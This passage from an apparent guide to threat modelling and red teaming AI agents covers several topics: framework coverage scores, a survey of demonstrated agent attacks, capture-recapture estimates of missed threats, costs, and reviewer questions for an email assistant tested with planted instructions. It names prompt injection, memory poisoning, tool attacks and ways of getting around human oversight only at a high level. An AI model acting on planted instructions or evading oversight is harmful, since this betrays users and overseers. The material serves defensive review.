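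OWASP's agent list had the highest coverage, at 65.3% of the 193 items, and MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%. An item counts as covered if it scores at least 2, which includes indirect guidance. Of the 126 items that OWASP's list covers, only 28 (14.5% of the total) scored 3. A team that worked through OWASP's whole list would still have to find its own mitigations for most of the 193 items.

These scores have several limitations:

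- *Weighting.* Every item counts equally, but the categories differ in size. Injection has 7 items, while data leakage has 34. A framework with excellent advice on prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk for language model applications, would gain very little from it.
- *Checking.* One certified professional carried out the first review of the AI-drafted threats. The method and analysis sections don't state how many people scored the frameworks or how often they agreed.
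- *Consistency.* The abstract claims that no framework covers a majority of any category. That can't be true if OWASP covers 65.3% of all items, because a framework that covered at most half of each category would cover at most half of the total.
- *Age.* The description of ATLAS refers to its spring 2025 release and 14 tactics, two fewer than it has now, so its score is probably out of date.

The exact percentages therefore matter less than which kinds of threat scored badly. The weakest category across the 16 frameworks was non-determinism, meaning that an agent may plan the same task differently each time. A reviewer shouldn't assume that using a catalogue led the team to consider this.

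### Threats that someone has tested

A catalogue can include threats that nobody has carried out against a working agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) separates these from threats that have been demonstrated. It identifies 32 families of threat from 66 studies, such as memory poisoning and collusion between agents. It then examines 22 studies that carried out at least one attack and published code, prompts, data or test scripts.

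Those 22 studies concentrated on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Fewer of them tested ways to get around human oversight or attacks that persist across sessions. Sixteen targeted single agents and six targeted multi-agent systems. Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps describe their sample, not the whole field.

Two of the studies, which compared ways of connecting agents, show why a reviewer should ask exactly what a test measured. In one, agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable when an attacker altered the messages between them. In the other, chains generally leaked less personal data than most other arrangements. These results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the studies measured different harms. A report that called chains "secure" or "insecure" without naming the attack would be misleading.

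The email company has also named threats that it hasn't tested. Its tester sent 200 planted instructions, but nobody has tested the telephone call or measured how often the assistant picks the wrong contract. The reviewer could ask the company to mark each listed threat as tested, partly tested or only named.

### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams search the same system independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

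Suppose one team at the email company finds 24 threats and another finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 24 threats, or half. If it also found half of all the threats, its 20 must be half of the total, which is therefore

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different threats, so they missed about 8.

This assumes that the second team was as likely to find a threat the first team had missed as one the first team had listed. In practice, some threats are easy for everyone to find. Both teams will probably think of a planted instruction, and both may miss the file names. In the experiments with STRIDE, some categories were also easier to find than others, whichever method the teams used.

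The next table shows what could lie behind the same results if there were actually 54 threats, 18 of them easy and 36 hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that exist | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| First team finds | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Both find | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both miss | 1 | 21 | 22 |

The formula works within each column, since 15 × 12 / 10 = 18 and 9 × 8 / 2 = 36. It fails for the combined figures because the easy threats make up most of the overlap, which makes the second team look more thorough than it was. The estimate of 8 missed threats should have been 22. The formula also underestimates missed threats if both teams use the same catalogue or language model, because they will tend to find and miss the same threats.

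Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the teams describe two shared threats so differently that the reviewer fails to match them across the two lists, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 48. If one team searches only for accidents and the other only for attacks, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimate will be far too high.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate is subject to chance, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range for the total from the 32 threats already found up to about 48. The total also doesn't measure how serious the missing threats are. When two teams have searched the whole system with similar methods, it is sensible to treat 8 as a low estimate of how many threats they missed.

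Few companies will pay for two full teams, but a reviewer can produce a second sample in an hour or two by writing a short list of threats before reading the team's. If the reviewer thinks of ten real threats and the team's list has only four of them, the team should probably search again.

### Costs and the evidence on incidents

The studies of STRIDE counted threats on paper, not security incidents, so they can't show that threat modelling prevents incidents. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* cites earlier research in which practitioners agreed that threat analysis leads to a more secure product. Their opinion deserves some weight because they see flaws that teams fix before release, but they can't know whether anyone would have exploited those flaws.

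It would be difficult to test directly whether threat modelling prevents serious incidents. If 10% of companies have a serious incident in a year and threat modelling halves that, a randomised trial would need more than 400 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing companies that do threat modelling with those that don't would be easier but much less reliable, because the first group probably takes other precautions as well. It may also notice more of its incidents, which would make threat modelling look harmful.

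Red-team results and retests give better evidence about individual attacks and mitigations, but not about how often a real attacker would have tried.

The time threat modelling takes is easier to estimate. *ThreatForest* roughly estimates 90 to 120 minutes for a manual session with several people from different teams. Five people in a two-hour meeting would use ten working hours, before anyone writes up the results. A thorough search takes much longer. Scandariato and colleagues calculate that one analyst, working at the speed of the students in the first two years, would need up to 7 working days to go through every possible threat in their smallest diagram, and up to 26 for the largest.

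Whether red teaming is worth its cost depends on the decision it informs. If the email company's tester charges £800 a day, ten days of testing and £2,000 for running models would cost £10,000 in total. That is more than the £8,800 a year the company expected to lose through planted instructions when employees approved every draft. But if the assistant sent every reply itself, the 84% chance of losing a £200,000 contract would mean an expected loss of £168,000 a year. Spending £10,000 to find out whether that danger is real would be easy to justify, provided the company is willing to act on the answer.

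### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer with only a few hours could start with five questions.

| Question | Sign of failure | At the email company |
|---|---|---|
| When did someone last check each assumption? | The assumptions have no dates | "Never" beside the 2% of bad drafts is honest, but someone should now test it |
| What has changed since the last version? | The system changed and nobody revised the threat model | The supplier replaced the model on 12 October, and the record shows what the company decided |
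| Which listed threat does each test address? | The tests match no listed threat | The planted instructions match a branch of the attack tree, and the two unscripted days are a deliberate exception |
| Which high-ranked threats has nobody tested? | The most serious threats have no test and no reason for leaving them out | The telephone call is untested because the rules of engagement excluded it |
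| Who has to act on each finding? | A finding has no owner or deadline | Someone has to rename the confidential files and rerun the tester's question |

A company can fill in all these boxes without becoming any safer, which critics of red teaming call "security theater". The reviewer should therefore pick one serious threat and follow it from the diagram to the test, the finding and the fix. At the email company, the reviewer could ask an engineer to send a message from the assistant to an unlisted address, then watch whether the mail server rejects it.
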